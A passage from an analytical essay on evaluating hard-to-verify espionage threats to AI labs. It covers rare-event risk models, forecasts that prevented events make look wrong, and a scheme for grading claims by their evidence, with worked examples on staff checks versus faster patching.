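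The 2025 report received few detailed responses. The White House did not reply to Perrigo. OpenAI told him it was unclear what the claims about its security referred to, but said they "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, agreed that American AI companies are poorly matched against Chinese attackers. He reasoned that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable. He was arguing by analogy, not confirming that anyone had penetrated a particular lab.

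Some testimony describes activity that would leave traces outsiders can look for. Former counterintelligence and special operations staff told Harris and Harris that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to delay data centres through lawsuits. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that independent researchers investigating similar claims have found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign against data centres. This doesn't refute the claim about lawsuits, since one of those researchers studies online influence campaigns, and such research may not reveal hidden payments. Tax filings and court records would be a better test.

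### Fixed probabilities for an adversary who adapts

Bioterrorism is the clearest example of the problem of rare events, because there have been too few attacks to estimate probabilities from how often they happen. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a risk assessment that ranked 28 disease agents. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a given target, choosing a given agent and obtaining it. The assessment's model multiplied these probabilities along each sequence of steps and combined the results with estimates of the harm.

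The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and models far more detailed than the data could support. Reviewers can find all of these flaws without observing an attack.

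The review also objected that the model gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were natural events such as earthquakes (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*). The paper gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. It says experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it choosing planes as weapons, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant.

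The illustration is a little unfair, because any precisely described attack is unlikely even when some attack is certain. If terrorists are sure to strike one of 100 targets with one of ten weapons, the average combination has a 0.1% chance, but the probabilities of all 1,000 combinations add up to 100%. Treating attack probabilities as fixed causes a more serious problem when the defender changes its defences. Suppose the company faces eight exploit attempts and two bribery attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, so it expects one theft a year. If it blocks every exploit and the number of bribery attempts stays fixed, it should expect 0.2 thefts. But if half of the blocked attackers turn to bribery, it will face six bribery attempts and should expect 0.6 thefts.

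The review proposed three kinds of model that, like adversarial risk analysis, derive the attacker's best choice from the attacker's aims. In one, attackers see the defences and respond. David Banks, one of the five committee members who wrote the article, helped develop adversarial risk analysis, so his support for such models is not independent evidence that they work.

DHS promised to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 edition would not have altered the committee's view of the method.

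### Warnings that look false afterwards

A warning can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose experts tell a company that its model weights have a 60% chance of being stolen within a year under its current defences, but only a 10% chance if every large transfer needs a second person's approval. The company adds the rule, and no theft follows. If the 60% forecast is scored against this outcome, it gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But the 10% forecast is the one that applied once the company added the rule, and it scores 0.01.

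But the quiet year doesn't show that the experts were right. If the chance of theft had been only 5% even without the new rule, a quiet year would have been just as unsurprising. Anyone who predicts an attack that doesn't happen can say that the defence worked, so the experts should state their forecasts with and without the rule in advance, and say what evidence a prevented attack would leave, such as blocked transfers. This test is still imperfect, because attackers who notice the rule may never try, leaving no evidence.

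Comparing firms gives better evidence. If twenty similar firms add the rule and twenty don't, the experts' forecasts imply about two thefts in the first group and twelve in the second. Firms that feel more threatened may add the rule sooner, so the comparison is fairest if the firms that add it first are chosen at random.

OpenAI's reply to Harris and Harris fits more than one explanation. The former researcher may have been wrong about the flaws, or he may have been right and OpenAI has since fixed them. He said he didn't know whether anyone had. OpenAI could settle the matter without publishing the details by letting an independent auditor compare his account with its repair records.

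### Grading and reporting claims

The company can give each claim one of five grades according to its best evidence:

- **Observed:** a real attacker did it.
- **Demonstrated:** it worked in a test.
- **Argued by analogy:** something similar happened elsewhere.
- **Testified:** someone says that it happened or is possible, but others can't see the evidence.
- **Conjectured:** someone has reasoned that it could happen.

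The order is only a guide, since a witness with direct access may provide better evidence than a loose analogy. A single statement may also need more than one grade. For example, Harris and Harris's claim about leaking signals is demonstrated for a small model's architecture but conjectured for a large model's weights, unless the redacted passages contain stronger evidence.

A grade describes the evidence and shouldn't stand in for a probability. ODNI tells analysts to separate how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and not to put both in one sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that sentences combining the two confused senior readers. The table shows an invented entry for the recruitment warning.

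| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A foreign service has tried to recruit engineers at AI firms of our size in the past two years |
| Grade | Testified |
| Likelihood | 25% |
| Confidence | Low, because all three reports come from one briefing |
| Interests | The agency that gave the briefing wants funds for a new programme, and one adviser sells staff vetting |
| Dissent | One adviser thinks the agency mistook a competitor's recruiters for spies |
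| What would count against it | A cleared auditor finds no specific case in the agency's files |
| Expiry date | 12 months from today |

Reports should quote dissenters in their own words. Harris and Harris include a former OpenAI researcher who rejected their view that lab executives underestimate espionage. He thought the executives understood the danger and didn't care, but said this was a guess. He too believed that China had probably penetrated OpenAI, so readers shouldn't mistake his disagreement about the executives' motives for doubt about the main claim. Organisations can punish dissent. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability.

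Trying to state what evidence would count against a claim sometimes shows that no evidence would. Harris and Harris predict that Chinese suppliers will deliver data-centre parts more and more slowly, and say the delays will be a sign that China is diverting parts to its own projects. They add that buyers will probably blame high demand, but high demand alone could cause the same delays. If delays are 95% likely with diversion and 90% likely without it, seeing them should raise a 10% estimate of the chance of diversion to only 10.5%. A better test would compare delivery times for Chinese parts with those for similar parts made elsewhere, since diversion should delay only the Chinese ones.

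An expiry date forces somebody to renew or withdraw the claim. Claims about a particular lab's flaws might need a date a few months away, while claims about how states recruit informants could last for years. New evidence can also change a claim's grade before the expiry date. In October 2026 Fortune reported that the FBI had arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting a secret recording device in a conference room. If a court confirms the allegation, the company could grade secret recording by an AI lab's own staff as "observed". The accusation alone doesn't justify that grade, and a conviction wouldn't show that a foreign state was involved unless the evidence also established this.

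### Dropping the weakest claims

The company can now test whether its choice between staff checks and faster patching depends on claims it can't verify. Each row of the table gives invented figures for how much each option would reduce expected annual losses, in millions of dollars, if the claims in that row are true. The rows cover separate losses, so the company can add up each option's savings.

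| Grade of the claims | Staff checks | Faster patching |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Demonstrated | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Argued by analogy | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Testified | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Conjectured | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Total without conjecture | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Total without conjecture or testimony | 2.2 | 2.4 |

If both options cost the same, staff checks are the better choice based on all the evidence. Leaving out the conjectures doesn't change this, but leaving out the testimony makes patching the better choice. The decision therefore depends on the recruitment warning, which is the only testimony in this example.

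Dropping the warning treats its probability as zero, which is a useful test but too low an estimate. The company should next find the probability above which staff checks save more than patching. If the warning's probability is w, staff checks save 2.2 + 1.2w and patching saves 2.4 + 0.2w (in millions of dollars a year), so the threshold is 20%. Three independent reports would put w at 75%, far above the threshold, but one briefing repeated three times would put it at 25%. At 25%, staff checks lead by only $50,000 a year, and a small change in any of the estimates could reverse the choice.

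Harris and Harris use a similar test when they argue that spending on data centres, chips and power would pay off even if superintelligence is decades away, because demand for today's AI is already high. That is a good reason to build capacity, which customers will pay for whether or not spies are a threat, but it doesn't justify every security measure they recommend. Shielding a building against eavesdropping, for example, is worth much less if nobody is trying to eavesdrop.
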